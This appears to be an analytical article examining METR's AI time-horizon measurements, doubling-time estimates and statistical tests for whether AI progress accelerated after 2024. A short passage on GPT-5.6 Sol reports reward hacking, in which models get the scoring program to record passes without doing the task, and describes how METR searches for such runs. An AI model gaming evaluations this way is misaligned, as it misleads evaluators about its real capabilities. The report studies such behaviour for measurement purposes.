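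The early measurements affect claims about how much faster AI is now improving. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares time horizon growth of about 10 times a year now with about 3 times a year before 2024. Tripling every year means doubling about every 230 days, which matches the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the new GPT-4 value. If GPT-2's time horizon was anywhere between 0.5 and 3 seconds, the early growth rate would be between 2.8 and 4.4 times a year.

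Kwa also argues that the long trend is hard to distort. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error in human times that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. Suppose METR's times for long tasks are twice what they should be, and the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 160 minutes instead of 320. Measured from GPT-2, the doubling time would rise from 191 days to 207, or 8%. Measured from GPT-4, it would rise from 151 days to 179, or 18%, so including the early models does make the estimate steadier, as Kwa says.

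He also passes on a warning from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in time estimates for long tasks could make the 2025 acceleration look larger or smaller than it was.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, makes the case against using the early models. Its author first used only TH1.1 data, called the value of the earlier points for forecasting "questionable", and said the latest models mattered more. Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that some of the curves in the reanalysis would probably not fit the earlier trend. The author then added the old models and found a visible kink, but still thought it was probably better to use TH1.1 alone.

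There is good reason to give the old points less weight when estimating the current pace. GPT-2's horizon mostly reflects whether it can choose the right answer or complete a word, while a recent model's horizon reflects whether it can plan, use tools and recover from its mistakes over hours of work. Improvement in the first skill between 2019 and 2020 is weak evidence of how fast the second is improving in 2026. If growth did change pace, METR's 196-day doubling time is also an average over two periods and is inaccurate for both.

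The kink in the trend is a weaker reason to discard GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the claim that growth used to be slower depends on those models as much as extending the seven-month trend does.

The early models could also matter for long forecasts if the recent pace does not last. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have sped up growth since 2024 by training models to carry out long series of actions, and that this could be a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If growth returned to its old rate, the early slope would be useful again, but forecasts would then depend on whether the old doubling time was 171 days or 243.

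## Which models count as the frontier

METR fits its trend only to record-setting models, meaning each one has a longer 50% horizon than every measured model released before it. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* defines the frontier the same way, as the running maximum of METR's horizons for 26 models. In January 2026, METR counted 17 record-setting models among the 33 with TH1 horizons and 11 among the 14 with TH1.1 horizons.

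METR's published TH1 horizons are enough to identify 16 of the 17 frontier models. The last is probably o1-preview, which passed 44% of the HCAST tasks. That is between the scores of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38%) and the October 2024 version (46%), both of which set records.

The frontier consists of the best models METR has measured, which may not include the best that exist. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritizes models whose results feed into assessments of the risks of autonomous AI. In August 2026 it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

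### Narrow records and omitted models

The rule does not account for measurement error, so a model can enter the trend because of a difference much smaller than that error. On TH1, GPT-4o set a record with 9.2 minutes against 8.5 for the November 2023 GPT-4, although the top of the interval around each figure is about four times the bottom. Claude Opus 4.1 set a record with 114 minutes against Grok 4's 109, while Claude Opus 4 did not, with 86 minutes against o3's 94. Claude 3 Opus scored below the November 2023 GPT-4 on TH1, with 6.4 minutes, but narrowly beats it on TH1.1, with about 4 minutes against 3.6.

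Counting only record-setting models also favours overestimates. If two models are equally good and METR overestimates one, that model is more likely to enter the trend, and later models then have to beat its inflated horizon. This bias grows with the number of models measured, and METR measured far more models in 2025 than in 2023, so the bias could make the trend look steeper. The effect is probably small, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all the models together.

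The published TH1 horizons allow a rough test. The fits below start in 2023 and end with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models in the fit | Number | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Record-holders | 13 | 166 |
| Record-holders that METR re-measured for TH1.1 | 10 | 164 |
| Record-holders and four that fell short | 17 | 162 |

The doubling time in the first row agrees with METR's figure of 165 days, even though the row leaves out o1-preview. Adding the four models that fell short of the frontier (Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) shortens the doubling time by only 4 days.

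A trend fitted to all 33 models would probably be slower. The remaining models include open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models, and METR says some of the models it did not re-measure were far from the frontier at release. If most of these models date from 2025, they would lower the late end of the trend line.

The second row shows whether the models that METR dropped explain the faster trend on TH1.1. METR left out models that were no longer available, that needed major changes to their scaffold or that had been far from the frontier. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had all set records on TH1, but none had a TH1.1 horizon in January. Removing them changes the TH1 doubling time by 2 days, while METR's TH1 and TH1.1 figures differ by 35 days, so nearly all of that difference comes from the re-measured horizons.

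Fitting the 11 record-holders since 2024 that have published TH1 values gives a doubling time of 131 days, but METR reported 109. o1-preview lies too close to the fitted line to account for the difference. METR may have used a different set of models for that fit. If so, the starting date does not explain all of the fall from 165 days to 109 on TH1.

### Release dates

Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the day its developer first announced it publicly. They report that using estimated training dates instead left their results largely unchanged.

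Dates can still matter in a short window, because they affect both a model's position on the chart and whether it counts as a record. METR plots o3 at its release in April 2025, but OpenAI had shown an early version in December 2024. With the December date, o3 would come before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would no longer count as a record. The doubling time in the fit from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 would then lengthen from 90 days to 99. The April date is better here because OpenAI changed the model before releasing it, and METR tested the released version.

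Developers also have unannounced models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including such models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

### A 50% or an 80% success rate

The choice of success rate can change which models look like advances. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was the longest on record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

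The gap between the two horizons depends on the steepness of the fitted curve. With the formula from METR's model, the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness. A fivefold gap, typical of the models in the original paper, corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was nearly elevenfold, which corresponds to about 0.58. Part of that came from the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, which had generally lowered 80% horizons.

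For models up to o3, the doubling time was almost the same at an 80% success rate (204 days) as at 50% (207 days).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* for a success threshold above 50%. He says that 50% success does not show reliability, and that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure the newest models at 80% or 95%. He is right that 80% horizons are further from the limit of the task set than 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, and METR has many tasks of that length.

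The 80% horizon is not more precise than the 50% horizon. When METR fitted about a dozen alternative curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5. The 80% horizon also almost doubled when METR counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes.

### Tools and scaffolds

A horizon is measured for a model together with the software that runs it. METR compared Vivaria, its old testing software, with Inspect by running five models on the TH1 tasks in both.

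| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The changes for models other than GPT-4o and o3 could be noise, but they are large enough to change which model holds a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not set a record on TH1 because GPT-5 already had 138 minutes. Its 164 minutes under Inspect would have beaten GPT-5's TH1 result, though GPT-5 might also have scored differently under Inspect.

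On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same horizons for the three models that METR ran in both. But because GPT-4o is the oldest model in the TH1.1 fit above, even using its Vivaria horizon of 6 minutes instead of 5 lengthens the doubling time from 90 days to 94.

METR also gives some models more help than others. Most models in the original paper ran in a basic scaffold that let them issue one command at a time. METR built different scaffolds for o1-preview and o1, which had trouble using tools. At each step, o1 proposed six commands and scored them, and its scaffold ran the one with the highest score. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the rest. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do. If the extra work raised o1's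 horizon, some of the growth in 2024 came from METR's effort.

### Leaving out one model at a time

Kwa and colleagues tested how much their forecast depended on the models by redrawing the set of models at random 10,000 times. This shows how much the results vary overall, but finding which models are responsible means refitting the line with one model left out.

The table uses the record-holding models with published horizons, through Claude Opus 4.5. The TH1.1 fits cover fewer models than METR's, so each model has a larger effect on the result.

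| Fit | All models (days) | Without the March 2023 GPT-4 | Without GPT-4o | Without Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 since 2023 (13 models) | 166 | 144 | 173 | 173 |
| TH1.1 since 2023 (7 models) | 131 | 104 | 137 | 133 |
| TH1.1 since 2024 (5 models) | 90 | not in the fit | 120 | 81 |

The original GPT-4 is the oldest model in both fits to models released since 2023, and it lies well above the line. Removing it shortens the doubling time by 22 days on TH1 and 27 days on TH1.1. Removing any other model changes the doubling time by at most 7 days.

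The fit since 2024 depends in the same way on GPT-4o, and removing that model lengthens the doubling time by 30 days. Removing Claude Opus 4.5 shortens it by 9 days, because that model lies below the trend line. No other single removal changes it by more than about a day. The 89-day doubling time thus depends less on the newest of these models than on GPT-4o's horizon of about 5 minutes, from May 2024.

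### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limit of the task set

The balance changes with the models of 2026, which are the hardest to measure. When METR's test saturates, the confidence interval widens, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas scores on an ordinary test bunch up near the maximum. The interval widens because no TH1.1 task is longer than 30 hours, so once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, there are no harder ones to show where its ability ends.

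In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the model's 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the task set has so few very long tasks. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved a 14.5-hour estimate, apparently the one from before the March correction, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks account for most of that drop. Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on the four ranged from 0 to 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of them and in 86% of its attempts on the fourth.

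Training on the public tasks could have produced this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising a program or model, which Claude Opus 4.6 also does well in other tests. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Other reasonable analyses also give lower figures.

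| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR adjusted for noise by adding extra random error to the task lengths, observing how the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. It warns against relying on the exact results, because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

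These differences change the doubling time moderately. In the fit from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, it is 91 days with the 12-hour horizon and 98 days with 7 hours 11 minutes. It would be 75 days with 66 hours, the upper end of the interval. In the fit that starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the private-task figure lengthens the doubling time from 109 days to 131. Neither fit adjusts the older models' horizons, which would also differ slightly on private tasks.

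Longer tasks would raise the limit, but they are expensive. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end of that interval is below the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, so it is uncertain whether Mythos Preview set a record.

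Mythos Preview's time horizon is given only as "at least 16 hours", but an ordinary regression needs an exact value. Entering 16 hours gives a doubling time of 94 days since GPT-4o, compared with 91 days when Mythos Preview is left out. Entering 55 hours gives 83 days. Treating a lower bound as a measurement therefore tends to make growth look slower than it was.

Cheating is a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. Models sometimes get the scoring program to record a pass without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the scores.

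METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The lowest estimate presumably counts cheating as failure and the highest as success. METR considers none of the three robust. The two higher estimates exceed the length of the longest task in the set, so they depend on extrapolating the fitted curve.

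Calculating the doubling time from only two models is the simplest way to see how the choice of models affects it. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours). GPT-5.6 Sol, released about 214 days later, has a horizon of 11.3 hours, which is 1.08 doublings higher. Dividing 214 days by 1.08 gives a doubling time of about 198 days.

| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | Doubling time from Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (days) | From Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes (days) |
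|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 198 | 152 |
| 71 hours | 57 | 53 |
| 270 hours | 38 | 36 |

The middle column mixes two versions of METR's analysis because the 320-minute figure predates the March correction. The last column assumes that the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%.

These two-point figures are only illustrations, because they include all the error in both measurements, with no other models to average it out. Claude Opus 4.5's interval on TH1.1 was 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from 170 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours implies a doubling every 107 days, while starting from 729 minutes, the horizon would have shrunk. The choice of starting model is also arbitrary. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is slightly shorter than Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, so starting from that model would show a small decline.

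Whether GPT-5.6 Sol enters METR's trend depends on how cheating is scored. If its time horizon is scored at 11.3 hours, it sets no record and doesn't affect the slope, but at 71 or 270 hours it becomes the newest point in the fit and has a large effect on it. The table below adds Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 16 hours to the earlier TH1.1 values.

| First model in the fit | GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours (excluded) | At 71 hours | At 270 hours |
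|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 123 days | 114 days | 107 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 94 days | 88 days | 79 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 109 days | 92 days | 76 days |

A fit through all the record-holders narrows the range of doubling times from 38–198 days to 79–94 days since GPT-4o, but the trend in the shortest window still depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol is scored. Growth since February 2025 looks slower than growth since May 2024 if Sol is excluded, and slightly faster if its horizon is taken as 270 hours. The evidence for a further speed-up in 2026 would then depend on one model whose horizon METR does not trust.

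Longer tasks would show whether a 71-hour horizon is plausible, but METR would still have to decide how to score runs in which the model found a way around the task.

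## Statistical tests for an acceleration

The doubling time can be shorter in a later window by chance, even if growth did not speed up, because horizons scatter around any trend line and the window may contain only a few models. To test for an acceleration, one estimates how often a single steady trend would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

### How a break test works

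The test starts by assuming that one straight line describes the logarithm of the horizon over the whole period, with the models scattered randomly around it. This is the null hypothesis. The alternative is that the trend follows one line before a certain date, called the break, and a different line after it.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend to suit the data. A break is credible only if they fit better by more than chance would explain. The standard method, the Chow test, measures misfit by the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For n models,

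F = [(RSS_one − RSS_before − RSS_after) / 2] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (n − 4)]

The numerator is the reduction in scatter from using two lines instead of one, divided by two because the second line adds a slope and an intercept. The denominator is the scatter that remains around the two lines. With ten models, F exceeds 5.14 by chance 5% of the time, provided the errors are independent and about equally large.

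The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the break date was fixed before anyone looked at the data. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026), a study of trade in the Roman Mediterranean, tests for breaks at 260 and 310 CE because historians already associate those years with crisis and transition. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the best one will find a false break more often. Five independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real rate for five of them is between 5% and 23%. A simple, slightly too strict correction multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of an F at least that large under the null hypothesis) by the number of dates tried.

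Not knowing the break date also makes the later growth rate less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, applies the Chow test to its own measure of progress and finds a break in December 2025. Since then the measure has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is held fixed and 1.7 to 5.0 months if it is chosen again in each of 1,000 resamplings.

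The two lines in a Chow test do not have to meet, so the trend may jump at the break as well as change slope. Some analysts rule out a jump, as Aghaei, Phillips and Kantz (2025) did in *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* by fitting two warming trends that had to join at the date of the change. For AI horizons, a jump followed by the old growth rate leads to a forecast of much slower growth than a lasting increase in slope does.

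### What METR's intervals leave out

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2019 is 162 to 223 days on TH1, and its interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. The one-day gap between them does not show that growth has sped up, because the two intervals cannot be compared in this way.

The windows are nested, so the fit since 2019 includes every model in the fit since 2023, which in turn includes every model in the fit since 2024. The long fit therefore doesn't isolate the earlier pace, and it is also a poor measure of the recent pace. In the ten-model stitched fit used above, the slope among the five models released since 2024 contributes less than 3% of the result, the slope among the five older models contributes 32%, and the remaining 65% comes from the distance between the two groups' averages. A proper test compares the older models with the newer ones and counts each model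 once.

The errors in the models' horizon estimates are also correlated, because the models all attempt the same tasks. Suppose two horizons are each uncertain by a factor of 2. If their errors are independent, the ratio between the horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, but if the errors are identical, the ratio is exact. METR computes each model's interval separately, so the published intervals do not show how strongly the errors of any two models are correlated.

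Errors shared by several models can also distort the slope. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, METR's data had only 14 tasks that take humans between one and four hours, the range that the leading models of 2025 had reached. If several of those tasks were unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizons of all the 2025 models would be too high, while GPT-4o's, at about 5 minutes, would barely change, making the trend since 2024 too steep.

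METR's intervals also omit the scatter between models, which fall above or below a smooth trend when, for example, one developer has a good year or another releases early. The seven-model TH1.1 fit since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, and its scatter implies a 95% range of 96 to 206 days, about twice as wide as METR's interval. That range includes METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, so the recent fit alone doesn't rule out the old pace, though METR's own fit has more models, which would narrow the range.

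### How fast the horizon has grown since 2023

Estimating the recent growth rate, the first question in the opening section, does not require a break test. Several analysts have re-estimated the rate from METR's data with different methods, and their results are close to METR's.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, replaces METR's two steps with a single Bayesian model of the kind used to score school exams. The model estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. With a straight-line trend and TH1.1 data, Moss gets a doubling time of 4.3 months (about 131 days), with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (113 to 155 days). METR's estimate is also 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. Moss considers his interval too narrow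 because the model treats human times as exactly known.

Changing the shape of the success curve also has a small effect. METR assumes a symmetrical S-shape. guyko81's *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* instead uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. The isotonic curves predicted held-out results better, with a squared error (Brier score) of 0.1115 against 0.1212 for the S-shaped curves. The analysis covers 18 models from March 2023 to December 2025 and includes a third measure, which summarises the whole success curve instead of one point on it.

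| Success curve | 50% horizon (days to double) | 80% horizon | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 121 | 121 | 128 |
| Isotonic curve | 130 | 111 | 130 |

METR tried about a dozen alternatives and found larger changes for individual models, with reasonable alternatives cutting recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. If the horizons of all four 2025 models in the seven-model fit fell by 35% and those of the older models did not change, the doubling time since 2023 would lengthen from 131 days to 147. That is an upper limit, since few models' horizons would fall by the full amount. In METR's comparison, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted held-out tasks best.

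The remaining doubt concerns the human times. The variations ErnestScribbler tried in November 2026 changed the doubling time by less than 10%, or at most 13 days for a doubling time of 131 days. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3, with little effect on the slope.

These results put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months. The analysts used largely the same models and tasks and fitted one straight line over nearly the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows, however, that the result doesn't depend on METR's choice of success curve. None of the analyses tests whether one line describes the trend correctly. Moving the starting date from 2023 to 2024 changes METR's figure by 42 days, more than any of these changes of method.

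### Whether growth became faster

No one appears to have published a formal test for a break in the trend of METR's horizons. The closest analyses compare a one-line fit with a two-line fit, using scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare one-slope and two-slope fits to record-setting models. Two slopes scored better. The author then repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the models, and the two-slope line still generally fitted better. The median break date was late April 2024, and the middle half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023.

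Another post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, used a similar score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and also found that two slopes scored better than either one straight line or a smooth curve. Software placed the break in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons.

One reader of the first post objected that BIC was an arbitrary way to compare the two descriptions, and suggested starting from explicit odds, such as four to one in favour of a single line, and updating them on the evidence. Removing models at random shows that the break does not depend on one or two points, but a pattern that arose by chance would also survive in most of the reduced data sets, because they still contain most of the same models.

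*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared eight trend shapes by how well they predicted later results. Epoch used METR's TH1.1 horizons and three other measures of AI progress. It fitted each shape to the models up to a certain date, predicted the results of models from the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process, starting in January 2024 for METR's data. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the METR horizons most accurately. Several upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. It describes its ranking method as approximate, not a formal test.

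Published horizons are enough for a rough Chow test. The table uses the same ten models as before, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and shows the result for each break that leaves at least three models on either side. The p-values assume that the break date was fixed in advance.

| First model after the break | TH1: days to double, before and after | p | Stitched: days to double, before and after | p |
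|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 273, 165 | 0.13 | 273, 131 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 218, 138 | 0.12 | 235, 104 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 214, 113 | 0.03 | 247, 90 | 0.002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 224, 124 | 0.05 | 258, 120 | 0.001 |
| o3, April 2025 | 213, 137 | 0.11 | 228, 158 | 0.04 |

The third row shows the test for a break at the start of 2024. On TH1, the RSS is 4.26 with a single line and 1.32 with two, which gives an F of 6.7 and a p-value of 0.03. If the analyst picked the date after seeing the data, multiplying the p-value by the five dates tried raises it to 0.15, which is weak evidence. On the stitched data, the smallest p-value is 0.001, and the same correction raises it to 0.006, which is strong evidence.

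The two task sets give different results because re-measuring lowered the horizons of GPT-4o and both GPT-4 versions and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old values, so the stitched data switch task sets near the suspected break, which could explain part of the apparent change. TH1 measured every model on one set of tasks, but that set was smaller and had fewer long tasks.

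The date of 2024 was only partly fixed in advance. Kwa and colleagues singled out 2024 before METR had measured the later models, but they already knew the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rise between those two models is a large part of the evidence for an acceleration.

BIC is more lenient than the corrected test. On the TH1 data, it favours two lines over one by 4.8 points, even when the break date counts as an extra parameter, but a steady trend could produce a break that large fairly often. The two LessWrong posts may still be right about the break, but their scores are weaker evidence against a chance result than they seem.

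Both tests also assume independent errors. Models from the same year attempt the same tasks near the limit of their ability, and developers build new models on older ones, so neighbouring points probably have errors in the same direction. This makes runs of points above or below a line more common than they would be with independent errors, so the true p-values are probably higher than those in the table.

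If the break falls between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the data from the ten models are not enough to distinguish a change of slope from a single jump. On the stitched data, two parallel lines with a doubling time of 253 days and a sevenfold jump between them fit almost as well as two lines with different slopes (p = 0.08 for the difference in slope). On TH1 the evidence for different slopes is weaker still (p = 0.19). However, the ten-model set leaves out the record-holders released between those two models. On guyko81's whole-curve measure, the horizon was 6.9 minutes for GPT-4o, 12.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.9 for o1-preview, 35.7 for o1 and 51.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rise was spread over nine months and several models, which suggests a period of fast growth more than a single jump.

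### The uneven scale between 2 and 30 minutes

The scale itself could also cause a change in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, and many models from 2023 and 2024 have horizons in that range.

Their reanalysis from October 2026 covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It compares four ways of relating human time to success, of which METR's original curve is one. The second, which they use as their baseline, gives every model the same steepness β. In that version, the logarithm of the odds that model j succeeds on a task of length t is

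αⱼ − β log₂(t)

where αⱼ is the model's ability. The third, Model 1, replaces log₂(t) with a curve f(log₂ t) that may rise at any rate or stay flat but may not fall. All the AI models share the same f, which therefore describes how difficulty for AI changes with human time.

The fourth, Model 2, also gives each task its own difficulty, which is f plus one random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. It allows repeated attempts by the same model to resemble one another, which matters because they agree more than independent attempts would. The baseline predicts that a model's attempts at a task will all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%.

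To test the approaches, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from fits to the other four, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Models 1 and 2 beat the baseline on all 12 scores, though for most individual AI models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Much of the improvement came from six GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These horizons fall within the flat range, and the fitted curve is nearly straight outside it. The new estimates changed those six horizons substantially and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

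Nguyen and Fithian did not estimate doubling times or test for a break, so the following account of growth between 2023 and 2025 is an inference. The flat range covers almost four doublings. If the horizon is read literally as human time, it should therefore have grown very fast while the leading models crossed that range and more slowly afterwards.

The isotonic horizons from guyko81 can also bend to follow a flat range, and they show this pattern.

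| Period | 50% horizon (minutes) | Days to double | Whole-curve measure (minutes) | Days to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to o1-preview, March to September 2024 | 1.6 to 46.5 | 40 | 3.2 to 18.9 | 75 |
| o1-preview to GPT-5.2, September 2024 to December 2025 | 46.5 to 372 | 152 | 18.9 to 264 | 120 |

The contrast in the 50% horizon is probably exaggerated, because each calculation uses two models and an isotonic curve falls in steps, so its 50% point can jump when a few results change. But the whole-curve measure, which is steadier, also grew faster in mid-2024 than later. A window that begins in early 2024 includes the crossing of the flat range, so a forecaster who extends that window's doubling time treats those easy doublings as typical.

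The acceleration would disappear if METR's published doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were excluded. About 5.6 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4 were below 2 minutes, and only 3.4 of the 6.5 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were above 30 minutes. Counting only these doublings would give a doubling time of 264 days before GPT-4 and 289 days after.

That correction would be a mistake, because of another result in the same paper. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities α from Model 2, which do not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes, and rescaled them to match METR's chart. The rescaled abilities reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's method estimates each model's horizon from its results on every task, and the flat range is a small part of the span, so the straight-line assumption had little effect on the ranking or spacing of the models. Nguyen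 and Fithian conclude that METR's figures may in effect measure ability rather than human time.

Rescaling stretches or shifts the whole chart, so it cannot create a bend. If METR's horizons rise more steeply after some date, the abilities do too. An R² of 0.996 leaves typical differences of perhaps a quarter of a doubling between the horizons and the abilities. Raising GPT-4's horizon by that much would shrink the speed-up after its release from 52% to about 41%, which is still a large change. The flat range therefore changes what the 2023 and 2024 horizons mean in minutes, but it probably does not explain the steeper line on METR's chart.

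Task horizons have probably grown faster since 2024 than before. The evidence for this is strong in the stitched data and weak in TH1, and both versions estimate the earlier growth rate from at most a handful of models.

### Whether growth is still speeding up

The third question, whether the doubling time is still getting shorter, requires comparing a straight line with curves.

Moss fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 data. A straight line means a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve lets the doubling time shorten steadily, and a power law lets it shorten or lengthen. A saturating curve levels off. Moss compared them by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the calibration of the predictions was nearly identical. The four fits are similar over the existing data but give different forecasts.

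| Trend shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
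| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three shapes that keep growing give forecasts for a one-month horizon that differ by less than a year, but their forecasts for a 125-year horizon differ by two and a half years. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date.

The power-law fit leans towards a shortening doubling time, and Moss reads it as evidence against growth slower than exponential. However, the TH1.1 data begin with the flat stretch of 2023 and early 2024. Any method that can fit only smooth shapes will fit an upward curve to a flat period followed by a steep straight line, even if the doubling time changed once and then stayed constant.

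After adding the older TH1 data, Moss found a kink in the trend that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The kink comes from the models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Moss had considered a two-slope line with a break around the release of o1, but did not fit one because each run took so long. The four smooth shapes still scored within about 3 points of one another, so their scores cannot show whether a two-slope line would have done better than all of them.

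A fit from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 excludes most of the flat stretch and gives a doubling time of 91 days. If growth were still speeding up, the oldest and newest models would tend to lie above the fitted line and the middle ones below it. Instead, GPT-4o is a third of a doubling below the line; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 are above it; Claude Opus 4.5 is almost half a doubling below; and Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly below. Six models are too few to establish that growth slowed, but they don't support a continuing acceleration through February 2026.

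The estimates for models released since then are too uncertain to show whether progress has accelerated. In April 2026, Lee wrote about the jump from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and said that the apparent acceleration of the previous months might be real or a statistical artefact. The later estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are even less precise.

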